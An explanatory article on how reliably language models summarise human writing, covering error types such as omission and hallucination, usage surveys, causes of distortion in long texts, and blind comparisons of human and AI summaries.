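# Summarising human writing with language models: how reliable the summaries are and what they mean for authors

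## Summarising a text with a language model

A summary is a shorter version of a text that keeps what matters most in it, such as the abstract of a scientific paper or the executive summary of a government report. Computer scientists have worked on programs that write summaries since the 1960s. The usual tool is now a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models. A user pastes or uploads a document, asks for the main points and gets them within seconds. The human-written document is the source text, and the model's shorter version is an AI summary. Delegated reading means letting the model read the document and relying on its output.

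What a good summary contains depends on what its reader wants it for. A single line may be enough for someone deciding whether to open a report, but far too little for someone who has to act on it. *Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998) lists five uses: finding a text in a collection, previewing a text before reading it, standing in for the text, refreshing the memory of someone who has already read it, and prompting someone to read it. Sparck Jones argued that nobody can evaluate a summary properly without knowing its purpose. For example, if public librarians choose new books from summaries of reviews, the proper test is whether they buy the same books as they would have after reading the full reviews. *Summarization* (Lin, 2009) similarly distinguishes indicative summaries, which help a reader choose what to study in depth, from informative ones, which cover the main content and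 often replace the original.

Most older programs produced extractive summaries, which consist of sentences copied from the source text. Such a program scores every sentence on features like its position and how often its terms recur, then prints the highest-scoring sentences in some order. This method is hard to beat for news, because reporters put the most important information first and the opening paragraph is already an excellent summary. Copied sentences can still mislead readers, though. As Lin pointed out, a pronoun separated from the sentence before it can seem to refer to the wrong person, and a date such as "last year" can seem to refer to the wrong year.

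Language models summarise a text by rewriting it. Their summaries are abstractive, which *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) defines as containing words and phrases that do not occur in the source text. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) traces the shift towards abstractive summaries to the Transformer, the network design that made fluent rewriting possible, and then to large language models, which can summarise without special training for the task. A model that rewrites can join two points that are forty pages apart or put a specialist's sentence into plain English. However, the reader no longer has the author's own sentences, and each new wording may claim more or less than the original. Which of these happens depends partly on how the model processes a long text.

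### Supplied texts and search answers

A chatbot can produce a short text in two different ways. The user can supply a document and ask for a summary, or the user can ask a question ("do naps help nurses on night shifts?"). To answer the question, the software searches for pages and the model writes a reply from what the search finds. That reply is a retrieval-based answer. People tend to call both kinds of text summaries, including the AI-written paragraph above a page of search results.

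Research on summarising has usually assumed that someone gives the program the source text. When nobody does, Lin explained, a search has to select the documents first, and a program designed for relevant documents may perform badly if the search goes wrong. So a retrieval-based answer can mislead even if the model condenses perfectly, because the search may have found an outdated page or a joke. The answer may also blend several authors' claims and credit one author with another's. Such an answer is also harder to check than a summary of a document the reader supplied, because the reader must first work out which page each statement came from.

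An error rate for chatbots that search the web for news is weak evidence of how well the same model would summarise a report that a user uploads, and vice versa. People often quote studies of the two tasks as if they measured the same thing.

### Kinds of error in one example

Take an invented paragraph from a report on a small study:

> We asked 42 night-shift nurses at one hospital to take a 20-minute nap during their break for four weeks. Eleven dropped out, most of them because they woke groggy. On a reaction test at the end of the shift, the 31 who finished made 18 per cent fewer errors than they had in the four weeks before. We had no comparison group, so we cannot rule out that the nurses simply got better at the test with practice.

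A summary that could safely replace the original text might read: "After four weeks of 20-minute naps, 31 night-shift nurses at one hospital made 18 per cent fewer errors on a reaction test. Eleven others dropped out, most because they woke groggy. There was no comparison group, so the improvement may be due to practice on the test."

Deleting the second sentence creates an omission, meaning that the summary leaves out an important point of the source text (here, two of them). Every remaining word is correct, yet a reader would conclude that the naps caused the improvement and that the nurses had no trouble with them. Coverage is the share of the source text's important points that a summary includes. If the paragraph has five (who took part, what they did, the fall in errors, the dropouts, the missing comparison group), the shortened summary covers three of them, or 60 per cent. This figure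 depends on which points one considers important. A statistician would put the comparison group first, and a ward manager might care more about the groggy nurses.

Suppose instead that the summary ends with "Six months later the nurses were still making fewer errors." Nobody tested the nurses after six months. This is a hallucination, a statement the model made up, with no support in the source text or in fact. A manager who believed it might permanently change the rota.

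Researchers often use "hallucination" more loosely. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted any part of a summary that the document does not support. They called it intrinsic if it misuses the document's own material, as "42 nurses made 18 per cent fewer errors" would, since both numbers are in the paragraph but describe different groups. They called it extrinsic if it adds information from outside the document, like the six-month follow-up. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summarising errors, notes that some researchers use "hallucination" to mean "not true" and others use it to mean "not in the text". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping classification schemes in use. A published "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader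 knows what its makers counted.

The muddle comes from confusing two properties, faithfulness and factuality. A summary is faithful if the source text supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true, whatever the source text says. Part of a summary can have one property without the other, as in this example: "Night-shift nurses, who tend to sleep less than people who work by day, made 18 per cent fewer errors on a reaction test after a month of naps." The remark about sleep is factual but unfaithful. It is true, but it isn't in the source paragraph, and a reader would suppose that the researchers had looked into how much the nurses slept. Conversely, if the researchers had miscalculated and the real fall was 8 per cent, a summary that repeated "18 per cent" would be faithful but not factual.

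Researchers disagree about whether a true addition to a summary is a fault. Maynez and colleagues gave the example of a news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary dated the election to 2016. The article never gave the year, but it was correct, and the journalist's own summary included it too. They argued for accepting true additions that improve the summary, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus. The choice can change whether human or model summaries score higher. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five recent models. On a collection of science writing, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source text counted as evidence, but recovered when the check also used outside knowledge. In their account, human writers more often add context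 on purpose, while models' additions are more often fabrications, and a check against the source text alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

A summary overgeneralises when it states a conclusion more broadly than the source text does. "Short naps reduce errors among shift workers" overgeneralises a study that tested nurses at one hospital, measured only their scores on a reaction test, and found an improvement that practice might explain. The manager of a haulage firm could think the summary applied to lorry drivers. This kind of mistake is easy to miss because the summary contains no invented number or event.

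A framing shift is a change of tone or emphasis that makes the same content look better or worse. For example, a summary might read: "In a flawed study that more than a quarter of participants abandoned, 31 nurses at one hospital made 18 per cent fewer errors on a reaction test after a month of naps; with no comparison group, practice alone might account for it." The facts match the paragraph, but the summary added the words "flawed" and "abandoned", and a reader would think the study was botched and probably not open it. The researchers had stated the weakness themselves, and the new wording makes their candour look like a criticism of them. A summary can just as easily make the study look better, for example by calling the nap "simple" and the drop in errors "striking".

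These errors call for different checks. Comparing each statement in a summary with the source text will reveal an invented follow-up, and will reveal an overgeneralisation if the checker is strict about scope. It cannot reveal an omission, because the summary contains no statement to compare. To find omissions, someone has to work from the source text and list what the summary should include. A framing shift can pass both checks. A low error rate may therefore mean that the model made few errors, or that the checks missed the errors it made.

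### How common AI summaries are

The largest usage figures are for retrieval-based answers. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in May that AI Overviews, the AI-written paragraphs above Google's search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. That figure does not show how many users read the paragraphs, which surveys measure more directly. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 60 per cent said they read AI summaries in search results and 30 per cent said they did not. The remaining 10 per cent were unsure, which is unsurprising because the summaries appear without being requested. Among adults under 30, 72 per cent said they read them, according to a chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search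 summaries* (2026).

The best recent figure on how many people use AI to summarise a text they have chosen comes from a survey of students. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. It found that 49 per cent had used AI at least once to summarise a relevant article while preparing assessed work, and about the same share considered this acceptable. The figure therefore includes both students who tried it once and students who no longer read articles at all.

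Only a minority of people use chatbots to summarise news so far. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people across the countries surveyed use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. About a third of those users (34 per cent) have chatbots summarise news for them, or three to four people in a hundred. In Canada and the UK, this was the most common use. The survey also gives a rough idea of how often people see only the chatbot's version. Across 27 countries, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news and 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so fewer than half of the users regularly went on to the article. The true share may be lower, because people tend to overstate how often they check sources.

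Researchers also use AI for reading, though the figures are less specific. Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, surveyed more than 10,400 researchers in March 2026 and announced the results in *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). Nearly half reported frequent use of AI for gathering information and editing, a category that includes summarising along with other tasks. None of these surveys shows how many people regularly give a model a whole document and read only the summary.

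### Reliability and authorship

Relying on a language model's summary of a text raises the question of how faithful and complete the summary is, and how its errors affect readers. Researchers can study this by comparing summaries with source texts and by testing readers. Another question is whether having a model do the reading devalues the author's work and effort.

An unreliable summary can misrepresent authors. If it turns the nurses' study into "Short naps reduce errors among shift workers", readers will hold the researchers to a claim they took care not to make. Even a flawless summary, which gives the reader all five points, leaves the researchers with one reader fewer, though they spent months on the study and chose each qualification in that paragraph. Whether they have lost anything, and whether anyone owed them the effort of reading, is a dispute about values that an error rate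 cannot settle. Nor would a high error rate show that using summaries slights authors, because someone who finds the study through a clumsy one-line summary and then reads all of it is a reader the researchers might not otherwise have had.

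## Why models leave out or change content

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about 1.33 tokens, so a 3,000-word article is roughly 4,000 tokens. The article and the user's request go into the model's context window, the text it can process at once. Text that does not fit in the window cannot affect the summary.

The model then writes the summary one token at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given everything in the window, and the software picks one, usually one of the most likely. The software adds that token to the window, and the model repeats the calculation. Many recent models first write working notes, where they can plan the summary or check a figure, but they produce these notes in the same way. This procedure does not guarantee that a sentence matches the source text.

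A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a mistake early in a summary can lead to more mistakes later. This might help explain a pattern in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), which split summaries by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, into fifths and scored each fifth for faithfulness. On Wikipedia texts of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.80 in the first fifth to 0.63 in the last. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, it hardly fell (0.73 to 0.71). These scores don't establish what caused the unfaithful sentences.

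### Texts longer than the window

Context windows used to be far too small for a book. GPT-3, the model that Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. They cut the book into chunks, had the model summarise each chunk, joined the summaries and had the model summarise the result, repeating this until one short summary remained. Each round shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. An alternative is incremental updating, which *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes as revising a running summary after each new chunk.

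A 100,000-word book can be summarised in two rounds. The first round cuts it into 20 chunks of 5,000 words and reduces each to 500 words, giving 10,000 words in all. The second reduces those to a final summary of 1,000 words. If details of a certain kind, such as qualifications on findings, each have a 30 per cent chance of surviving a round, and the rounds are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. About 9 in 100 such details would reach the reader, and a third round would leave about 3.

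The 30 per cent figure is invented for the example, and treating the two rounds as independent is probably too pessimistic. Details that survive the first round are likely to be more prominent, so they have a better chance of surviving the second. If that chance were 60 per cent, 18 in 100 details would remain after both rounds. A single pass from 100,000 words to 1,000 would also have to drop nearly everything.

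Summarising a book in chunks can cause omissions because the model condenses each chunk without access to the whole book. Wu and colleagues gave the example of small hints of love or resentment scattered through a novel. Each hint is too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary may miss one of the book's main themes. Missing context also led to errors, such as when the model was given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and described it as a proposal of marriage. Moving the cuts between chunks at random produced noticeably different summaries of the same book.

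Larger context windows mean that most books no longer need to be split into chunks. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists eight models with windows of 200,000 to 1.05 million tokens. A 100,000-word book is about 133,000 tokens and fits in all of them, while *The Lord of the Rings*, at about 640,000, fits in the three largest. Processing the whole text at once also seems to produce more faithful summaries. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o's summaries were more faithful with this method than with either chunk-and-merge or incremental updating, on every collection of texts tested.

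However, developers still have a reason to keep inputs short. Belcak and colleagues calculated that each token a model writes costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. They recommend condensing the text in the window often, and report little or no loss of accuracy on programming, tool-use and question-answering tasks, but they list no tests of summarisation. Some recent systems also still use chunking. In the last step of the system described in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025), the model receives only the joined chunk summaries of a story and is told to write a text that will "read like a complete story abstract". It cannot restore an event that the chunk summaries omitted.

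A model can also leave out content when the whole book fits in its context window. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics twice, once from the full text and once from memory, given only the title and author. Language models, used as judges in place of human raters, then picked the more complete summary in each pair. They usually picked the one written from the full text, often by a wide margin. But they rated Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* more complete when written from memory, and the same was true of most of the summaries of *Ulysses*. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were unfinished, even though the model had room to write more. The judges did not check the summaries against the books, so they could have credited a summary from memory for events that are not in the book.

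### The beginning, middle and end

Models may summarise long documents poorly partly because they make less use of the middle than of the beginning and end. To test this, Wan and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4o, summarise sets of documents or the separate sections of scientific papers. They matched each summary sentence to the document or section it fitted best, then scored faithfulness by where that text appeared in the input. On four of the six collections, most models scored lower on faithfulness for text in the middle.

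They also reordered GPT-4o's input so that the most important documents came first, in the middle or last. For scientific papers, the order changed the faithfulness score by at most 2.1 points out of 100. But for sets of 100 documents totalling about 88,000 words, the score was 63 with the most important documents first, 67 with them in the middle and 85 with them last. The usual name for the problem, "lost in the middle", is therefore misleading, because summaries of the longest inputs were least faithful when the most important documents came first.

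The order of the source texts can also affect whose views a summary includes. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an earlier finding that summaries of tweets sorted by dialect could favour the group whose tweets came first.

Position affects newer models less, at least when they answer questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the document containing the answer among 19 others and moved it through five positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by 2.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model they tested. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that Claude retrieved specific facts about drugs no less accurately from the middle of its context window, even when the window was 97.5 per cent full. But in *MGAL* (2026), which tests models on long texts in several languages,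 accuracy was still lowest in the middle for tasks involving single words and for those involving whole paragraphs.

These results may not carry over to summaries, because a request for a summary usually doesn't specify what to look for, as a question does. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), the closest recent test on summaries, gave 13 open models several news articles at once and found that position had minimal effect. News articles are much shorter than books, though. Position did affect summaries in 2024, and the effect is probably weaker now, but readers of book summaries can't assume it has gone.

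### Training on human preferences

Developers also train models to write summaries that people like. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020 using human feedback, and Wu and colleagues extended the method to books a year later. People first write example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compare pairs of the model's summaries and mark the better one. A second model learns from these choices to give each summary a score. If summary A scores *a* and summary B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). This chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 73 per cent when A leads by one point. Further training pushes the first model towards high-scoring summaries, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

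Preference training does not score faithfulness separately. An error lowers a summary's score only if raters tend to notice errors of that kind. A rater can spot a clumsy sentence immediately but has to check the source text to spot a missing caveat. Preference training could therefore favour fluent, confident summaries over careful ones.

Wu and colleagues guarded against a similar problem with length by telling raters to take it into account. Otherwise, if raters preferred longer summaries, the model would learn to write the longest ones allowed. But when the model merged chunk summaries, raters compared the result with those summaries, not with the book. If a chunk summary had already turned the dance into a marriage proposal, a merged summary that repeated the proposal would have looked correct.

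People who had read the books gave the larger preference-trained model higher marks than a version trained only to imitate examples, though both did much worse than human writers. But these overall marks combine accuracy and style, so we can't tell from them whether the model gave up one for the other. A fluent summary can still leave out a lot. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the preference-trained model's best-rated summary is a smooth account of his first term, but it omits his upbringing and marriage, both of which the best human summary covers. It is plausible that preference training makes summaries less faithful, but these ratings do not establish it.

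### Habits and facts from training

Models learn to summarise from the texts they train on, and some human summaries include facts that aren't in the source text, as the journalist's did in the London mayoral example. A model trained on many such summaries will learn to add facts too. Maynez and colleagues noted that summarising models learn to do this, adding knowledge from their training data.

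By similar reasoning, a model could learn to drop sample sizes and caveats from training on news stories and press releases about science, which often omit them. Researchers could test this conjecture by training models on collections of texts that differ only in how carefully the writers hedge, then comparing the models' summaries.

A more direct way to test whether facts from training override the source text is to change the names in an article so that it contradicts what the model has learned. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) did this with PEGASUS and BART, two summarising models older than today's chatbots. Training them on altered articles reduced the number of wrong names in their summaries, especially where the article conflicted with what the model had learned.

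The evidence is mixed on whether newer models rely more on stored knowledge or on the text they are given. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models often fell back on stored knowledge when a reasoning problem asked them to assume something false. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) cites several studies in which models did the same despite having relevant text in the context window. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, however, cites research in which models relied more on the supplied text. Its own experiment cannot resolve the question, because the models were told to ignore what they already knew about each book, but the comparison did not check whether they followed that instruction.

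If stored knowledge does affect summaries, it does the most harm to authors with surprising findings, while authors who repeat the common view would never notice it. For instance, if the nurses in the earlier example had made more errors after their naps, the study would contradict the model's training, which probably taught it mostly that naps help. A summary that shifted towards that view would reverse the study's only finding.

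### Repeated rewriting

Each time a model rewrites a text, it can change the meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the text described a bus being fined instead. After 100 rounds, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion.

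Few people will read a summary that has been through a hundred rewrites, so the early rounds matter more. After two rounds, the text still included the lorry driver and the fine, but "slabs" had become a single slab, the car was damaged instead of written off, and its value had become "up to" £50,000. A reader would have no reason to suspect any of these changes. Texts translated through French lost facts much more slowly than those translated through Thai, and stricter instructions and less random word choice also helped. The models also lost facts when they only rephrased English texts. All the models were small, and none was asked to summarise.

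Larger models have the same problem when they edit documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents such as accounts, recipes and subtitles. They asked for an edit and then for its reversal, which should restore the original. For example, a model would split a ledger by type of expense and then merge it again. After one edit and reversal, GPT 5.4's documents scored 94.3 out of 100 for similarity to the original, and after ten they scored 71.5. The three best models lost 25 per cent of the content on average.

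These figures also give a rough check on the survival arithmetic for chunks. If each round trip had independently preserved 94.3 per cent, about 56 per cent (0.943¹⁰) would have remained after ten. The actual figure was well above that, so the damage slowed down, and multiplying the losses would have overstated the total.

The errors were also unevenly spread. About 80 per cent of the total loss came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while other round trips left the document almost intact. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly altered it. If summaries go wrong in the same way, checking a few sentences will usually find no errors, and the errors that remain will look like ordinary content. But summaries may go wrong differently, because an editor has to keep everything and a summariser has to drop most of it. Newer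 models may also do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 over the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

### Choosing without a stated purpose

Even a model with none of these faults would have to leave out most of a long document, and what it can safely leave out depends on the reader. The prompt "Summarise this" does not specify whether the reader is a ward manager or a statistician, so the summary will tend to include whatever summaries of similar texts usually contain.

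Users can reduce the guesswork by telling the model more about what they need, but the available tests cover general instructions, not the purposes of particular readers. Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the beginning, middle or end of its input, which improved faithfulness somewhat, but the instruction to focus on the middle was unreliable. On medical papers, GPT-4o summarised the middle sections most faithfully when told to focus on the beginning.

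Telling the model what to keep had a clearer effect in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), where a second model made investment decisions from summaries of company filings. The share of decisions that differed from those based on the full filing fell from 31.5 to 21.2 per cent when the summarising model was asked to include the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point.

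A user can also ask for a supporting quotation after each claim. The reader can then search the source text for the quoted words, which makes invented claims easier to catch but does not reveal omissions. It is less clear whether the request makes the model write a more faithful summary. Lee and colleagues tried a related method, in which software compared two models' summaries with passages from the filing and chose the better-supported one. The share of changed decisions fell only slightly further, to 19.5 per cent.

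## Blind comparisons of human and machine summaries

In a blind comparison, raters score human and AI summaries of the same text without knowing which is which. This keeps their opinions of AI out of the scores. The result still depends on how good the human summary is, so it does not show whether the AI summary is good enough to rely on. An AI summary can beat a poor human one and still mislead readers.

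In the best-known early comparison, *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had graduate students compare summaries by people, by older summarising programs and by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The five tasks included summarising news, dialogue and computer code, with 50 texts for each. The students preferred the GPT models' summaries to the human ones on every task. Pu, Gao and Wan concluded that most conventional research on summarising was no longer necessary.

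Other raters found hallucinations in 43 sentences of GPT-4's summaries and 151 sentences of the human ones. However, they counted any sentence that added information from outside the source text, even if it was true. Based on percentages in the paper, about 107 of the 151 human sentences were additions of this kind. Without the additions, the totals would be roughly 44 for the human summaries and 26 for GPT-4's, so additions account for most, but not all, of the difference.

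The human summaries were also a weak standard for comparison. The summaries of single news articles came from sites such as the Daily Mail's, and Pu and colleagues noted that some of the human summaries lacked fluency or gave incomplete information.

### The 2026 comparison

Liu and colleagues retested the 2023 finding in 2026 with newer models and far more raters. They used five collections of texts that already had human summaries.

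| Source text | Human summary | Texts that people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | Editors' synopses | 300 |
| Scientific papers | News articles for general readers | 300 |
| Several news articles on one event | Combined summaries | 200 |
| Recorded conference talks | Abstracts of the papers presented | 300 |
| European Union laws, in 24 languages | Official summaries | 720 |

The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. For each text, three raters saw the source and six summaries in random order, one by a person and five by the models. Nobody told the raters that a person had written one of the summaries. The raters were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. To qualify, they had to score 20 practice texts much as a specialist with a doctorate had, and 167 of 787 candidates passed.

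Raters scored each summary from one to five on four qualities: informativeness (capturing the key points), coherence (being well organised and easy to read), conciseness (avoiding repetition and padding) and faithfulness. Faithfulness had a looser meaning than usual, since raters could accept a widely known fact that was missing from the source text. They then ranked the six summaries from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

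Liu and colleagues turned these rankings into win rates. The human summary's win rate against a model is the share of comparisons in which raters ranked the human summary higher. Suppose three raters rank six summaries of one law, and three of the summaries get these ranks:

| | Human | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Raters 1 and 3 preferred the human summary to model A's, and rater 2 did not, so the human summary's win rate against model A is 2/3, or 0.67. Its win rate against model B is 1. The published figure is the average over all the texts, and 0.5 would mean no preference. The calculation ignores how much better a rater thought one summary was than another. Rater 1 thought model A's summary was almost as good as the human one and rater 3 thought it was the worst of the six, but each of these counts as one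 win for the human summary.

Raters usually preferred the human summaries, whose win rates against the five models ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. The scores for separate qualities differed less than these win rates might suggest. Human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence. A preference for longer summaries can't explain the win rates, because the human summaries were shorter.

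Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because they asked only which summary was better overall, and smooth writing swayed the raters. This can't be the full explanation, since their own raters also ranked the summaries overall and still preferred the human ones. Scoring informativeness and faithfulness first may have made them pay more attention to content, or the human summaries may have been better than those in the 2023 study.

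The instructions given to the models made some difference. In the main test, each model received detailed guidance on what to include. On a subset of 120 texts, Liu and colleagues replaced this with a single sentence asking for a summary, and the human win rate rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on informativeness and from 0.68 to 0.74 on faithfulness. When they instead told the models to list the most important claims and the evidence for them before writing, the rates fell to 0.66 and 0.65. Someone who types only "Summarise this" therefore probably gets a worse summary than the model could write.

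### Judge models

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models, called judge models, to grade summaries instead. Liu and colleagues also used their five models as judges, on about 11,500 texts. The judges favoured the human summaries slightly more than the crowd workers did, giving them win rates of 0.70 to 0.95.

To check the judges' scores, Liu and colleagues compared them with the crowd workers'. Six summaries form 15 pairs. Depending on the judge and the quality being rated, a judge agreed with most of the human raters on 72 to 84 per cent of pairs, or about 11 to 13 of the 15. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

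Judge models have known biases. The order of the summaries can affect their scores, so Liu and colleagues shuffled it. Judges can also favour their own writing, so the main results leave out each model's scores for its own summaries. With those scores included, the human lead over Claude on faithfulness fell from 0.49 to 0.26 points. Claude was only one of five judges, so to move the average by 0.23 points, it must have scored its own summaries about 1.15 points (5 × 0.23) higher than the other four judges did, a large difference on a five-point scale. A study that used only Claude to compare Claude's summaries with human ones could easily pick the wrong winner.

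Leaving out the scores a model gave its own summaries does not correct for any preference for AI writing that all the judges share. Such a preference would have favoured the machine summaries, which still scored lower than the human ones.

Liu and colleagues also asked each of the five models to write an abstract for their own paper, which none could have seen in training. The researchers found eight errors, with at least one in each abstract. Claude, for example, wrote that the paper used eight measures of language instead of seven and named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters, mistakes that few readers would notice.

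One of the eight is debatable. Gemini wrote that letting models judge their own summaries mainly raises their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues marked this as reversing their finding, because the bias changed whether the human or the model scored higher only on coherence and conciseness. Gemini was wrong about informativeness but arguably right about faithfulness. By Liu and colleagues' own figures, the average boost was largest for faithfulness, at 0.14 points, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the other three qualities.

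### When human writers add context

Accepting only the source text as evidence can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a journalist's article and an AI summary each make ten claims about the invented study of napping nurses. Seven of the journalist's claims come from the study, and three are true background, such as how common night shifts are. Eight of the model's claims come from the study, one is true background and one is made up. If the check accepts only the study as evidence, the journalist scores 0.7 and the model 0.8. If it also accepts reliable outside evidence, the journalist scores 1.0 and the model 0.9.

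This helps explain the result mentioned earlier for science writing, where the human summaries scored lower than the models until outside knowledge also counted as evidence. Liu and colleagues used automatic fact-checkers, which split each summary into single claims and look for evidence for each. With only the source text as evidence, the human summaries scored 0.69, and the five models scored between 0.72 and 0.75.

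That reversal may be partly circular. The human articles were already published, so a web search for one of their claims could return the same article, which would then count as support. The result for the other four collections is more secure, because the human summaries scored about 0.06 above the models' average even when the source text was the only evidence.

### Specialists as raters

Crowd workers may miss mistakes that a specialist would catch. For *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) recruited ten doctors with an average of 22 years' experience. Each wrote a 200- to 300-word answer to one clinical question, knowing that colleagues would judge it. Three models, Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered the same questions. Each doctor then rated all four answers to five questions that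 other doctors had answered. The 200 ratings took more than 120 hours, or over half an hour each.

The doctors put the human answer first in 26 of 50 rankings. Choosing at random among the four answers would have put it first in 12 or 13. Sonnet scored nearly as well as the human answers for correctness, with 9.12 out of 10 against 9.14. The largest difference was in usefulness, where the human answers averaged 8.14 and Sonnet 7.34. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but with only ten questions, the study could easily have missed a real one.

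The blinding worked only partly. The doctors identified the human answer 32 times out of 50 (64 per cent), and guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Some clues had little to do with quality, such as typing errors in the human answers and AI answers presented as systematic reviews. Doctors who spotted a colleague's work might have ranked it higher for that reason. But doctors said they also recognised human answers by real merits, namely their clinical judgement and the way they interpreted evidence instead of listing it. Doctors did not always prefer the answer they recognised as human. One identified it correctly but thought GPT-4o's answer might be more useful because it gave doses.

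To produce these answers, the software searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and gave the models only the abstracts it found. Some of the doctors' complaints, such as missing key references, could therefore be due to the search. A model summarising a paper that the user supplied wouldn't have that problem.

### Human summaries written for another purpose

Many comparisons use existing human summaries, which were often written with a different aim from the one the raters had in mind. Fonseca and Cohen (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?*, compared AI summaries of scientific papers with summaries from peer reviews, which other researchers write for a journal or conference. The AI summaries won 83 per cent of the votes for best summary, but Fonseca and Cohen declined to call them superior because differences in what the writers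 were trying to communicate can affect raters' preferences.

The same objection applies to the 2026 comparison, where a news article stood in for a summary of a scientific paper. A further test by Liu and colleagues helps to answer it. They were concerned that the models might have seen the published summaries in training, so they paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new ones. The workers followed the same instructions as the models, so both wrote for the same purpose. With the new summaries, the human leads in informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five collections. On scientific papers, for example, the lead in informativeness grew from 0.34 to 0.43 points. A mismatch in purpose therefore does not explain the human lead. The mismatch may even have made the lead look smaller, although the increase could also mean that the models had seen some of the published summaries in training.

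A 2024 trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's financial services regulator, tested narrowly focused summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. According to the news site Riotact (2024), the testers told the model to concentrate on references to the regulator and explain what those references meant. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that five assessors gave the human summaries 61 points out of 75 and the AI summaries 35. The assessors called some of the AI output "wordy and pointless" and said that checking it could create more work than it saved. Nobody had told them that AI was involved, though three said afterwards that they had suspected it.

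The trial is now mainly of historical interest. It used Llama 2, which the testers had spent only a week adjusting, and Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* notes that there were just five submissions.

Press writers at the journal *Science*, who write briefs of 250 to 350 words telling reporters about new papers, ran a longer test with their own work as the standard. For about a year from early 2024, they had ChatGPT Plus summarise about 64 papers they had already covered. Eisenstadt (2025) concluded in *Can ChatGPT help science writers* that ChatGPT Plus did not meet the team's standards. On the Grammar Girl podcast episode *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI*, Eisenstadt said the average scores were between two and three out of five.

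ChatGPT restated a study's findings in simpler language without explaining what they meant or how they fitted into earlier research. Eisenstadt said it could "transcribe" a study but not "translate" it. It did better with review articles, which already contain much of that explanation. It also called studies "groundbreaking" so often that the team told it to stop. That fits a comparison by Peters and Chin-Yee, in which chatbot summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse*.

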